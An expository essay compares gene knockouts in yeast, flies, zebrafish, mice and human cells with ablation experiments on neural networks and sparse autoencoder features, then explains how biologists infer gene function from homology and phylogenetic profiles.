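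A confirmed phenotype can still be a poor guide to a gene's role. Males without the gene *CG6153* make normal-looking sperm that fail to collect in the storage organ. Calling it a "sperm gene" would be misleading because it is also active in other tissues, and plants and yeasts have versions of it. Part of its protein resembles a protein that attaches to the proteasome, the cell's machine for destroying proteins. Rocha and colleagues suggest that it has a general role at the proteasome that matters particularly to maturing sperm.

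The team studied another gene, *CG11103*, because silencing it enlarged part of the wing. Flies without it looked normal, but the females were sterile. Their eggs developed too much nervous tissue and too little skin, a typical sign of a fault in Notch signalling, the signalling between neighbouring cells that determines which of them become nerve cells. The team then deleted a related gene, *CG10795*, and saw the same kind of defect. The genes' role may be broader than Notch signalling, since their human versions affect endosomes, compartments that sort proteins inside the cell and are needed for Notch signalling.

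### Why a knockout can mislead

**A duplicate gene compensates for the loss.** Genomes contain many pairs of similar genes that arose by copying, and either gene may do the work of both. In yeast, nonessential genes are more likely than essential ones to have a relative elsewhere in the genome. But duplicates don't explain everything. Giaever and Nislow note that deleting one member of a pair often affects growth, and Xie and colleagues say that experiments have only partly confirmed that duplicates compensate for each other.

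**The cell adjusts other genes.** Andrea Rossi, Didier Stainier and colleagues showed this in zebrafish in *Genetic compensation induced by deleterious mutations but not gene knockdowns* (2015). When they silenced the gene *egfl7*, the embryos developed severe blood vessel defects, but most fish with a disabling mutation in the same gene looked normal.

The team tested whether the silencing molecule had harmed something else by injecting it into the mutants, which no longer had a working *egfl7* to silence. An off-target effect should have harmed the mutants as much as normal embryos, but the mutants were much less sensitive to the molecule. They had raised the activity of related genes, the emilins, while the silenced embryos had not. Supplying emilin messenger RNA to silenced embryos partly repaired their blood vessels.

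*Genetic compensation triggered by mutant mRNA degradation* (El-Brolosy, Kontarakis and colleagues, 2019) traced compensation to the breakdown of the faulty gene's messenger RNA. Cells destroy many messenger RNAs that contain an early stop signal, and this destruction leads the cells to raise the activity of genes with similar sequences. Some mutants that made no messenger RNA from the faulty gene showed no such rise and had more severe defects. Geneticists can therefore avoid this form of compensation by deleting the whole gene or the DNA that switches it on.

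Compensation could also explain why Rocha and colleagues failed to confirm the two fertility genes, since it would leave silenced flies sterile and mutant flies fertile. Rossi's test would settle this by applying the silencing RNA to flies that lack the gene. If it still sterilised them, it must have been acting on something else.

Yeast can also compensate more slowly, through mutation. A strain that grows badly without a gene may acquire a second mutation that helps it grow, and descendants with that mutation take over the culture. Giaever and Nislow advise working with a population of cells for each deletion, because a single clone may carry such a mutation.

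**An early death hides a gene's later roles.** In 24% of the consortium's 4,969 mouse lines, no mice without the gene survived to weaning, and in another 10%, fewer than half the expected number did. For these lines, the consortium tests mice that still have one working copy. These mice may well look healthy, since many inherited diseases appear only in people with two faulty copies.

Whether a mouse survives a knockout depends partly on its other genes. Lexicon used crosses between two strains, which tend to be hardier than inbred mice, and about 16% of its knockout lines died before weaning. Of 36 knockouts that both campaigns tested, 15 were lethal before weaning only in the consortium's inbred mice.

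When losing a gene kills an animal early, biologists can still study the gene by silencing it in only one tissue, as Rocha and colleagues did in the fly wing. But the team ran its later tests only on the 198 genes that flies could live without, so it is still unknown whether the other 62 affect fertility or resistance to stress.

### The arithmetic of a double knockout

If one gene covers for another, deleting both should expose it. Geneticists first need to know how much damage to expect from two unrelated losses. They measure fitness, which in yeast is the growth rate relative to normal cells, and multiply:

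$$\varepsilon_{AB} = f_{AB} - f_A f_B$$

Here $f_A$ and $f_B$ are the fitnesses of the single mutants, $f_{AB}$ is that of the double mutant, and $\varepsilon_{AB}$ is the genetic interaction. Suppose losing gene A cuts growth to 90% of normal and losing gene B cuts it to 80%. If the two losses act independently, the double mutant should grow at 80% of 90%, or 72%. These invented values show the main possibilities:

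| Without A | Without B | Expected without both | Observed | Interaction | Possible reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0 | The losses act independently |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.30 | −0.42 | Both genes support the same vital process |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0 | −1.00 | Each gene covers for the other |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.80 | +0.16 | Both proteins belong to one complex, which fails without either |

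Geneticists call the case in the third row synthetic lethality. *Functional modules predict cancer-relevant genetic interactions in mammalian cells* gives the example of *MAPK1* and *MAPK3*, two closely related human signalling genes.

Multiplying the single mutants' fitnesses is a choice, and a different rule could identify different interactions. Adding the two fitness losses predicts a fitness of 0.70 for the first row, almost the same as the product. But for single mutants with fitnesses of 0.5 and 0.4, the product is 0.20, while adding the losses predicts −0.10, which is impossible for a growing cell. According to *The Product neutrality function defining genetic interactions emerges from mechanistic models*, the product also predicts the growth of real double mutants better than adding the losses does.

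Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues made about 23 million double mutants of baker's yeast (*A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function*). They found roughly 550,000 negative and 350,000 positive interactions, so the fitness of about 4% of the double mutants differed clearly from the product of the two single mutants' fitnesses. They couldn't delete essential genes, so they used versions of them that work poorly at certain temperatures. Essential genes had about five times as many interactions as nonessential genes.

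The sign of an interaction is only a rough guide to its meaning. Negative interactions tend to connect genes with related functions, but *TheCellMap.org* (Usaj, Tan and colleagues, 2017) reports that most positive ones don't. The interpretation in the last row therefore fits only a minority of cases.

In people, 20,000 genes make about 200 million pairs, too many to test. *Functional modules predict cancer-relevant genetic interactions in mammalian cells* reports screens of groups of genes that other data suggested work together. These screens found 5 to 16 times as many interactions as among random pairs, but they will miss interactions between genes that nobody suspected of working together. Most studies also test pairs under a single condition, as *Large-scale mapping of environmental-genetic interactions* notes, so Wolpert's question applies to double mutants too.

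### Matching a gene by its whole profile of effects

A single phenotype such as slow growth has many possible causes. A long list of effects is more distinctive, and biologists can compare an unknown gene's list with those of known genes. For example, Usaj and colleagues place the uncharacterised yeast gene *FYV8* among genes that help fold proteins, attach sugars to them and build the cell wall, because its interactions with other genes resemble theirs. Neighbouring genes on a chromosome can also have similar lists simply because deleting one damages the next. Usaj and colleagues estimate that this could affect fewer than 7% of the genes they tested.

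Replogle and colleagues built such profiles for human cells with a method called Perturb-seq. They used CRISPRi to silence one gene per cell in a large mixed population, then sequenced each cell's RNA separately to identify the silenced gene and measure the activity of the others. Their main experiment covered 9,866 genes in a leukaemia cell line. About 31% of these genes clearly changed the activity of others when silenced, compared with 2% of controls. Of the genes that did, 771 had almost no effect on growth when silenced.

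They compared two genes by calculating the correlation between the genes' average profiles. Suppose silencing one gene changes four others by +2, −1, 0 and −1, and silencing another changes the same four by +4, −2, 0 and −2. The correlation is 1, although the second gene's effects are twice as large. Ignoring this difference in size is useful because CRISPRi doesn't silence every gene equally well.

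When two genes' proteins belonged to the same known complex, the genes' profiles had a median correlation of 0.61, against 0.10 for all pairs. As a test, Replogle and colleagues picked ten poorly understood genes whose profiles resembled those of genes for making one or the other half of the ribosome, which builds the cell's proteins. In nine of the ten cases, silencing the gene disrupted production of the half they had predicted.

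Their most detailed case is *C7orf26*, a gene with no known function. Its profile matched those of *INTS10*, *INTS13* and *INTS14*, three of the 14 core parts of Integrator. This complex in the nucleus helps produce small RNAs needed for splicing (the editing of messenger RNA). They had expected all 14 parts to have similar profiles, but most fell into separate groups.

A similar profile doesn't prove that two proteins touch, so the team ran biochemical tests. When they silenced *C7orf26*, cells lost much of their INTS10 protein. When they pulled INTS10 out of cells, the C7orf26 protein came with it, along with INTS13 and INTS14. They then made cells overproduce all four proteins and purified them as one stable complex. They concluded that C7orf26 is a core part of Integrator and proposed the name *INTS15*.

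It is less clear what this group of four does. Silencing Integrator's other main groups caused gross splicing defects, and cells failed to end their small RNAs at the right place. Silencing members of the *C7orf26* group had neither effect. Comparing which genes changed in activity did not reveal the group's function either. The profile had shown which proteins C7orf26 works with, but nobody had yet established what those proteins do, so its role could not be inferred from theirs.

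A gene's profile also depends on the cell type. Replogle and colleagues also silenced about 2,000 essential genes in a line of non-cancerous retinal cells. The median correlation between a gene's profile in these cells and its profile in the leukaemia cells was only 0.23, compared with 0.50 between two experiments on the leukaemia cells sampled on different days. More recently, *A genome-scale single-cell CRISPRi map of trans gene regulation* found that the effects of silencing a gene also vary between stem cells from different donors.

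The choice of measurement also matters. Mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy, have 13 protein-coding genes of their own. When Replogle and colleagues silenced nuclear genes that mitochondria rely on, the other nuclear genes responded in much the same way whichever gene was silenced. A classifier correctly identified the damaged mitochondrial complex 25% of the time from the response of the nuclear genes, and 64% of the time from the response of the 13 mitochondrial genes alone.

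Those 13 genes also gave a clue to the function of *TMEM242*, another gene whose role was unknown. Silencing *TMEM242* changed the activity of the 13 genes in much the same way as losing ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes most of the cell's fuel, and it reduced the cells' oxygen use. Another group independently used biochemistry to show that *TMEM242* helps assemble that enzyme.

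## Removing features from a network

Geneticists can't check a knockout result against the gene's true function, because they don't yet know that function. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, ran the same kind of experiment on a machine that engineers already understand. They simulated the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers, and removed its transistors one at a time. After each removal, they checked whether the processor could still start the games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

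Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing one of the rest sometimes stopped only one game. Transistors form simple circuits, such as ones that add two binary digits, and a game fails if it needs a circuit that no longer works. A transistor whose removal stops only Donkey Kong is therefore part of a circuit which that game needs, rather than a "Donkey Kong transistor".

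The experiment therefore shows that a transistor is necessary for starting a game, but not what the transistor does. It also doesn't show that other games could run without that transistor, or that the 1,565 transistors with no effect are useless. Jonas and Kording think the removals would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single operation, such as the same sum, at every step. Interpretability researchers can get closer to this than neuroscientists, because they can write thousands of prompts that differ in only one respect.

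### Three ways to remove a component

An activation in a network always has some value, so a researcher who removes it must choose a replacement. The replacement is usually zero (*zero ablation*), the activation's average over a collection of inputs (*mean ablation*), or its value on another input, often chosen at random (*resample ablation*). These methods can lead to different conclusions about the same component. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 on true statements and 4 on false ones. A later layer subtracts 5, and the model answers "true" if the result is positive. On a true statement, the result is 6 − 5 = 1, so the model answers "true".

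| Replacement | Neuron's activation | Result | Apparent contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 1 | – |
| Zero | 0 | −5 | 6 |
| Mean of equally many true and false statements | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Value from a false statement | 4 | −1 | 2 |
| Value from another true statement | 6 | 1 | 0 |

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all these replacements on one scale. They pair each true statement with a false one that differs only in the asserted fact. If $m$ is the midpoint between the neuron's two activations, $\Delta$ is the activation on the false statement minus that on the true one, and $v$ is the replacement, then the "dose" is

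$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

For a true statement, a dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes its information about truth, and −1 gives it the value for the false statement. In the example $m = 5$ and $\Delta = -2$, so zero ablation has a dose of 2 × 5 / (−2) = −5, which makes the neuron signal "false" five times as strongly as a real false statement would. Mean ablation has a dose of 0 only because the collection is balanced between true and false statements. If 90% of the statements were true, the mean would be 5.8 and the dose 0.8, so most of the information would remain.

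Extreme changes to a component's activation can also cause damage unrelated to the component's function. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) raises this objection to an earlier study that used zero ablation to argue that language models contain a "language network". The ablated neurons may have had unusually large activations, in which case setting them to zero would disrupt the model whatever they represented.

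Zero is a more natural value for SAE features, which are inactive on most inputs. To ablate feature $i$, researchers usually subtract its contribution $f_i(x)\,d_i$ from the activations and leave the rest unchanged, including the SAE's reconstruction error. The resulting activations can still be ones that never occur naturally, such as those for Korean text with the Korean feature removed.

### Why activity does not predict effect

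Researchers often shortlist features whose activity correlates with a behaviour, then ablate only those features or steer with them. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that records of activity do not, in general, determine the effect of such an intervention.

In one of their examples, two activations are always equal on natural inputs, but the output depends only on the second. The first therefore predicts the output perfectly, even though changing it alone has no effect. The same records could have come from a network whose output depends only on the first. More generally, an intervention may push activations in a direction that they never vary along on natural inputs. Many networks then fit the records equally well but respond differently to the intervention, so no statistic computed from the records can determine the size of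 the effect or even its sign.

Researchers who have the network's weights can resolve this ambiguity by calculating the gradient $\nabla F$, which gives the response of the output $F$ to a small change in each activation. For an ablation, the predicted change in output is

$$-f_i(x)\; d_i \cdot \nabla F(x)$$

In the earlier example of a feature that no later layer uses, the rest of the network receives only $0.8x_1 + 0.6x_2$, so the gradient is (0.8, 0.6). Feature 2 has direction (−0.6, 0.8) and strength 5. The predicted change from removing it is −5 × (−0.48 + 0.48) = 0, which is correct even if the feature's activity tracks Korean text perfectly.

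Guo and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, each with an SAE at one layer. The eleven tasks included naming capitals, completing repeated patterns and simple addition. They chose features using 7,063 prompts and measured effects on 1,755 others. Among ablations that changed the output, the gradient correctly predicted whether the answer became more or less likely in 91 to 97% of cases, depending on the model. Predictions from a linear probe, which fits a straight line between a feature's activity and the output, were right in 17 to 35% of cases.

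Random guesses would be right about half the time, so the probes' score needs explaining. The probes read only the last token of the prompt, and many of the chosen features were never active there. The probes predicted no change for these features, which counted as a wrong answer. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, the gradient predicted an effect for about a third of the chosen features where the probe predicted almost none. Part of the gap therefore comes from reading only the last token, though probes that averaged over all tokens still overestimated the effects.

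One case shows what this means for choosing features. Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" with a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature that a standard activity-based method ranked first barely changed this. Ablating the one it ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403, although the change to the activations was only a quarter as large. (Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their overall results, so it is an illustration and not a typical case.)

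The gradient reliably predicts the effect of only modest changes. It still nearly always predicted the right direction when steering with a feature at its highest observed activation. At five times that strength, the actual effect differed from the prediction by more than half the prediction's size for most features.

### Whether a feature has the same effect everywhere

An accurate measurement of a feature's effect on one prompt may not hold for the next. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, developed Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis (FEGA) to measure how much a feature's effect varies. They take up to 64 contexts in which the feature is active and run Gemma 2 2B on each with and without it. Both runs use the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, so errors in the reconstruction don't count as effects of the feature.

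For each context, FEGA records the change in the score of every token in the vocabulary and scales this list of changes to length 1. The main measure is the average similarity between the lists $v_i$ from $n$ contexts:

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq k} v_i \cdot v_k$$

$C$ is 1 if removing the feature always changes the scores in the same proportions, and about 0 if the changes are unrelated.

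Hoang and colleagues expected the result to depend on the kind of feature. A *value-like* feature is tied to fixed information, such as the fact that Paris is in France. If removing it only ever lowers the score of "France", its list of changes is the same in every context, so $C = 1$. A *pointer-like* feature supports an operation on whatever the prompt supplies, such as copying a word that appeared earlier. Suppose removing it lowers the score of "apple" in one prompt, "car" in another and "sofa" in a third, depending on which word the model should copy. These changes have nothing in common, so $C = 0$, even though the feature does the same job each time.

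To find pointer-like features, they looked for ones active on at least 90% of the examples in a task. The four tasks were copying, looking up a label defined in the prompt, applying a rule about invented words, and translation, which they regard as a mixed case. To find value-like features, they used a procedure that selects the features needed to change which country the model assigns to a city. They repeated this with three types of SAE.

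| | Pointer-like | Value-like |
|---|---|---|
| Features with enough data to analyse | 239 | 10,632 |
| One consistent direction of effect | 3 | 25 |
| Effects confined to a few directions | 3 | 14 to 36%, depending on the SAE |

The remaining features either had diffuse effects or fitted none of FEGA's categories. The pointer-like features clearly affect the model's performance. In one SAE, removing nine of them together cut accuracy on the label task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other equally active features left it at 93.6% on average.

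These results are a problem for steering, which presumably works best when a direction has the same effect in every context, but less of a problem for functional annotation. A feature that always promotes the word to be copied has a consistent role, but $C$ can't detect this because it compares individual tokens. Descriptions based on promoted tokens, such as those DAFI starts from, are likely to suit value-like features better.

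For one SAE, the procedure selected 12,900 value-like features, about a fifth of the dictionary, and probably not all of them concern countries. All the results come from one layer of one model.

### Removing every feature in a layer

Researchers usually ablate features that already have a label, which could bias their view of which features matter. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) avoided this by ablating every active feature in one layer of Geneformer, a model that processes the genes active in a cell much as a language model processes the tokens in a text. Geneformer's SAE features are labelled automatically.

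A program checks whether unusually many of the 50 genes closest to each feature's direction belong to a known biological process. It annotated 53.8% of the features.

Kendiukhov ablated each of the 4,065 features in 20 cells from a leukaemia cell line and measured how the features in three later layers changed. He counted a link whenever a later feature changed consistently and by more than half a standard deviation. The experiment took 17.7 hours on a laptop and yielded 1,393,850 links. The average feature had 343 links, and 72 features had more than 1,000.

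Eight of the 20 best-connected features had no annotation. About nine of 20 randomly chosen features would lack one, since 46% of all the features do. The data suggest that whether a feature has an annotation is a poor guide to how well connected it is, so Kendiukhov overstates the result in concluding that unannotated hubs dominate the map. A study of annotated features alone would still miss many hubs. Biologists similarly keep publishing on the protein families they already know best.

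A link also doesn't prove that the network uses the feature. Geneformer's layers add their output to a running total, so a direction stays in the activations until a later layer cancels it. Removing the direction could therefore change a later SAE's features even if no layer in between had used it. Changes in the model's final output are better evidence of use. In *Dissecting Chronos* (2026), a study of a model that forecasts time series, each of 392 single-feature ablations made the forecasts worse. But almost any disturbance to a trained network will do some harm, so it would help to know how much worse the forecasts get after removing a random direction of the same size.

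A feature's annotation may also fail to predict the effect of removing it. Kendiukhov's companion study, *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026), tested whether ablating an annotated feature mainly affects the model's predictions for the genes in its annotation. In Geneformer, the effect on those genes was typically 2.36 times as large as on other genes. In scGPT, another single-cell model, the ratio was 0.98, so the annotations did not help predict which genes ablation would affect most.

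### Working out the redundancy ratio

Kendiukhov also removed features in groups of three, one each from layers 0, 5 and 11, usually with related annotations. The redundancy ratio compares the joint effect with the sum of the separate ones:

$$R_{ABC} = \frac{|d_{ABC}|}{|d_A| + |d_B| + |d_C|}$$

Here $d$ is the change in a later feature, in standard deviations. If three features act independently, $R$ is 1. If they have equal effects and removing all three does no more than removing one, $R$ is 1/3. For two such features, $R$ is 1/2.

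The average ratio was 0.59 for triples with related annotations, compared with 0.74 for pairs in an earlier experiment. If removing each feature alone has an effect of 1, removing two together has an effect of 2 × 0.74 = 1.48, and removing three has an effect of 3 × 0.59 = 1.77. Removing the second feature therefore adds 0.48, and removing the third adds only 0.29.

Kendiukhov interprets the fall from 0.74 to 0.59 as a sign that redundancy deepens as more features are removed. But the ratio would fall even without deeper redundancy, because three features contain three overlapping pairs. Each pair overlaps by 2 − 2 × 0.74 = 0.52. If these were the only overlaps, the joint effect of the three features would be 3 − 3 × 0.52 = 1.44, and the ratio would be 1.44 / 3 = 0.48. The measured ratio of 0.59 is higher, so the triples are not evidence of redundancy beyond what the pairs already show.

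The overlap may arise because a feature in layer 0 acts partly through one in layer 5, rather than because the features duplicate each other. Removing the later feature would then add little once the earlier one is gone. The only triple that mixed two biological pathways had a ratio of 0.56, about the same as the others, which suggests that the overlap isn't specific to features with the same annotation. This evidence is weak because there were only eight triples in total.

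### Self-repair

Other components can also hide an ablation's effect by making up for the loss. The best-studied case is a circuit in GPT-2 small that completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads (components that move information between tokens) are mainly responsible for producing the name. When Kevin Wang and colleagues removed them, other heads took over.

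McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation between whole layers. It occurred even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might therefore encourage backups. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extended the finding to single attention heads on ordinary text, where the compensation was incomplete and varied widely.

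*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the backup heads mask the effect of removing the main ones. GPT-2 small normally scores the right name 2.57 above the wrong one, and removing the three main heads changes this margin by only 0.28. Removing them along with eight known backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

Gong and colleagues prove that measurements on the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from a component that does nothing. They therefore remove each candidate $u$ twice, once from the intact model and once after removing the main set $S$, and compare the sizes of the two effects:

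$$\text{score}(u) = \text{effect of removing } u \text{ after } S - \text{effect of removing } u \text{ alone}$$

This score ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage lowered the 94% to about 40%, so the score depends on which heads are removed and not just on weakening the model.

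Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of this compensation isn't a reaction to damage. They studied how four language models judge statements true or false, a task in which one or two neurons carry about half of the signal. Many later components push against these neurons even in the intact model. Ahmad and colleagues call them counterweights. The contribution of a component $r$ follows a straight line,

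$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is the dose applied to the main neurons and $\gamma_r$ is negative for a counterweight. Suppose the main neuron contributes 4 to the right answer, and a counterweight contributes 1 minus half of that, or −1. The total is 3. Without the main neuron, the counterweight contributes 1, so the total falls by 2 instead of 4. This looks like repair, although the counterweight has followed the same rule throughout.

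Of 81 later components the team tested, 68 responded clearly to the dose, and 52 of those acted as counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the effects at doses in between. The team chose components associated with words for truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may differ elsewhere. In the GPT-2 circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights. It is still unclear whether this explains compensation in longer or less constrained tasks.

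The possibilities have different signatures when a researcher removes two components both separately and together. These are invented values for the damage:

| Arrangement | Without A | Without B | Without both | Sum of separate effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A acts only through B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A and B act independently | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B takes over if A is missing | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B is a counterweight to A, as above | 2 | −1 | 3 | 1 |

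Kendiukhov's features resemble the top row, and the GPT-2 heads resemble the bottom two rows. Researchers call both patterns "redundancy", but the two patterns require opposite corrections. Estimates of combined importance based on separate ablations are too high for components in a chain and too low for a component and its backup.

Compensation in a network also differs from the kind geneticists found in zebrafish, where mutants raised the activity of related genes. An ablated network keeps the same weights, so any compensation comes from later components computing different results from their changed inputs. Researchers therefore don't have to wait for or prevent slow adaptation.

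### Grouping features by what their removal changes

Replogle and colleagues' method of comparing whole profiles of effects could also work for unlabeled features, but nobody appears to have grouped all the features in a dictionary by the effects of removing them.

Several studies come close to this approach. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) identified the neurons most important for each of 46 tasks, removed each group and tested the model on all the other tasks. Removing the neurons for one language task lowered performance on other language tasks by 20.4%, but changed performance on other kinds of tasks by less than 0.5%. However, each group was labeled by its task from the start. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) collected 112,426 records of the language errors that follow damage, but it damaged whole weight matrices. *Brain-Inspired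 Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) grouped neurons by a statistical analysis of their activity and used removal only as a check afterwards.

The closest match is *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which groups the neurons that contribute to a model's answers on a particular set of prompts. For each neuron, it uses gradients to calculate how much each word of the prompt contributes to the neuron's activation, and how much the neuron contributes to each likely next token. It measures how similar two neurons are on each set of contributions, then combines the two similarities with a harmonic mean. Two neurons that respond to nearly the same words (a similarity of 0.9) but promote different tokens (0.1) score only 0.18, so they are likely to be placed in different groups. A language model then labels each group.

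In one test, Llama 3.1 8B had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, and gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Removing a group labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer at 93.4%, which fits the label. Removing a group labelled "Dallas Texas" also had an effect that fits its label, cutting "Austin" to 52.7% and raising "Oklahoma" to 22.1%.

The labels were less reliable on a prompt that led the model to give dangerous advice about pills 28% of the time. Removing a group labelled "pills safety redirect" raised this rate to 88%, as the label suggests. But removing "medication safety deflection" lowered it to zero, and removing "unsafe pill advice framing" raised it to 56%, both the opposite of what their labels suggest. Profiles based on gradients can therefore suggest what a group does, but researchers still need to remove the group to check.

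Kendiukhov's experiment already produced a list of effects on later features for each of 4,065 features, which is the data a larger study would need. He counted the links in each list but did not compare the lists. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) offers one way to compare two features' effects: removing each feature from the same inputs and measuring how similar the changes in output are. But two features that are never active together would score zero, even if one did for Korean text exactly what the other did for English.

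Averaging each feature's effects over many inputs before comparing them would avoid this. Replogle and colleagues did much the same with cells. Averaging would suit value-like features, but the effects of pointer-like features would largely cancel out if the profile listed individual tokens. A profile that listed performance on different tasks might work better for pointer-like features.

### How far the knockout carries over

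Removing a feature from a network is far easier than removing a gene from an organism. An ablation lasts for a single run, so the network remains intact for later tests, whereas many gene knockouts kill mice before those tests can be done. A researcher can also limit an ablation to one token, much as a geneticist can silence a gene in one tissue.

Ablation is partly less precise than it seems, though, because it removes the SAE's estimate of a feature. In the earlier two-neuron example, the network represented features 1 and 2, both at strength 5, as (2, 4), but the encoder gave each a strength of only 2. Ablating feature 2 subtracts 2 × (−0.6, 0.8) and leaves (3.2, 2.4), whereas removing feature 2 at its full strength would leave (5, 0). The ablation in this case is closer to a knockdown than a knockout, and a weak effect may mean only that much of the feature remains.

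Backups are also harder to find when nobody knows which components belong together. Gong and colleagues began with a known set of heads. Without such a starting point, a researcher might have to test every pair of features. The 4,065 features in Kendiukhov's layer make about 8.3 million pairs. Testing them all at the speed of his experiment would take about four years on the same laptop and would still miss backups in other layers.

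Wolpert's question about taking the mutant to the opera matters more for features than for genes. Ablating a feature on an input where it is inactive subtracts zero, so the run doesn't change. Researchers therefore need inputs that activate the feature before they can learn anything by removing it, whereas a geneticist can delete a gene without knowing when it is active. Hoang and colleagues excluded 40% to 59% of their value-like features, depending on the SAE, because each had a measurable effect in fewer than eight contexts.

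## How comparison across species assigns function to genes

Nobody has tested the function of most genes in biologists' databases. Biologists usually assign a function to a new gene by finding a similar gene, often in another species, whose function is already established. This needs only a computer, but whether the assigned function is correct depends on why the two genes are similar.

### Descent, convergence and duplication

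Two features are homologous if both descend from the same feature in a common ancestor. Homologous features can have different functions. For example, a bat's wing and a human arm are homologous as forelimbs and contain the same bones, but only the wing is used to fly. Features that aren't homologous can also have the same function, as when a bat's wing and a butterfly's wing evolved separately, which biologists call convergence.

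Homologous genes are orthologs if they separated when one species split into two, and paralogs if they separated when a gene duplicated within a genome. For example, the genes for the α and β chains of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, come from a duplication in an early vertebrate. The human and mouse genes for the α chain are orthologs. The human genes for the α and β chains are paralogs, and so are the human α gene and the mouse β gene, even though they belong to different species.

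If a gene duplicates after two species have split, both copies are equally related to the single gene in the other species, so neither is the "true" ortholog. Biologists call such copies inparalogs. Copies from a duplication older than the split, such as the α and β genes in people and mice, are outparalogs.

### Copying a function from a similar gene

The quickest way to predict a gene's function is to compare its protein's amino acid sequence with every sequence in a database and copy the function of the closest match. *Phylogenomics*, a commentary from 1998, describes more careful methods. One is to check whether the ten or more closest matches agree, and to assign only a general activity if they don't. Another is to group genes into sets of likely orthologs and copy functions only within a set. The commentary recommends drawing an evolutionary tree of all the homologs, marking the known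 functions on it, and predicting the new gene's function from its position.

A gene tree can help biologists avoid copying the wrong function from a related gene. Suppose an ancient gene duplicated into A, which breaks down a sugar, and B, which breaks down an alcohol, and two species inherited both. Biologists have studied only the second species' copy of B. If they search for genes similar to the first species' copy of A, the closest match with a known function is B, so they wrongly conclude that A breaks down an alcohol. A tree would show that a duplication separates A from B, so the two may not carry out the exact same reaction.

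Related proteins can also keep similar folded shapes after their sequences have diverged too far to look alike. Comparing structures therefore finds more distant relatives than comparing sequences does, but it supports less specific conclusions about function. Enzymes with the same fold, for example, often share part of their chemistry but catalyse different reactions.

When a gene has clear orthologs in many species but nobody knows what any of them do, its conservation is still evidence that it matters. Mutations occur in every gene, and selection tends to remove the harmful ones, so a sequence that has changed little since yeasts and people diverged almost certainly matters to both. But selection does this whatever the gene's function is, so conservation alone doesn't reveal what the gene does.

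Wood, Lock and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden in plain sight*, found 410 fission yeast proteins of unknown role that have orthologs outside the yeast's own genus. Only 4.4% of them are essential under good laboratory conditions, compared with 29.2% of the other proteins. Biologists had recently worked out the roles of 140 other conserved proteins, and the largest group, 25, took part in detoxification. Many of the 410 may well matter only in conditions that standard laboratory tests don't include.

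### Matching patterns of presence and absence

Phylogenetic profiling, which Matteo Pellegrini and colleagues introduced in 1999, can connect two genes even if their sequences are not similar. If two proteins are useful only together, a species that loses one tends to lose the other too. Researchers therefore record which genomes contain a gene and look for other genes with the same pattern. The 1999 study used only 17 genomes but correctly assigned functions to a number of proteins in the bacterium *E. coli*, according to *Construction and analysis of protein–protein interaction networks*.

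In this invented example with eight species, a 1 in the table means that the species has the gene. Species 1 to 4 form one group of relatives and species 5 to 8 another. The closest relatives are species 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and 7 and 8.

| Gene | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U, unknown | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| K, helps make a vitamin | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
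| V, unknown | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| L, helps repair DNA | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| M, unknown | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

U matches K, and V matches L. If a gene were equally likely to occur in any four of the eight species, the chance of a perfect match would be the same for both pairs:

$$\frac{1}{\binom{8}{4}} = \frac{1}{70}$$

That is too high to be convincing. Among 20,000 such genes, about 286 would match U by chance.

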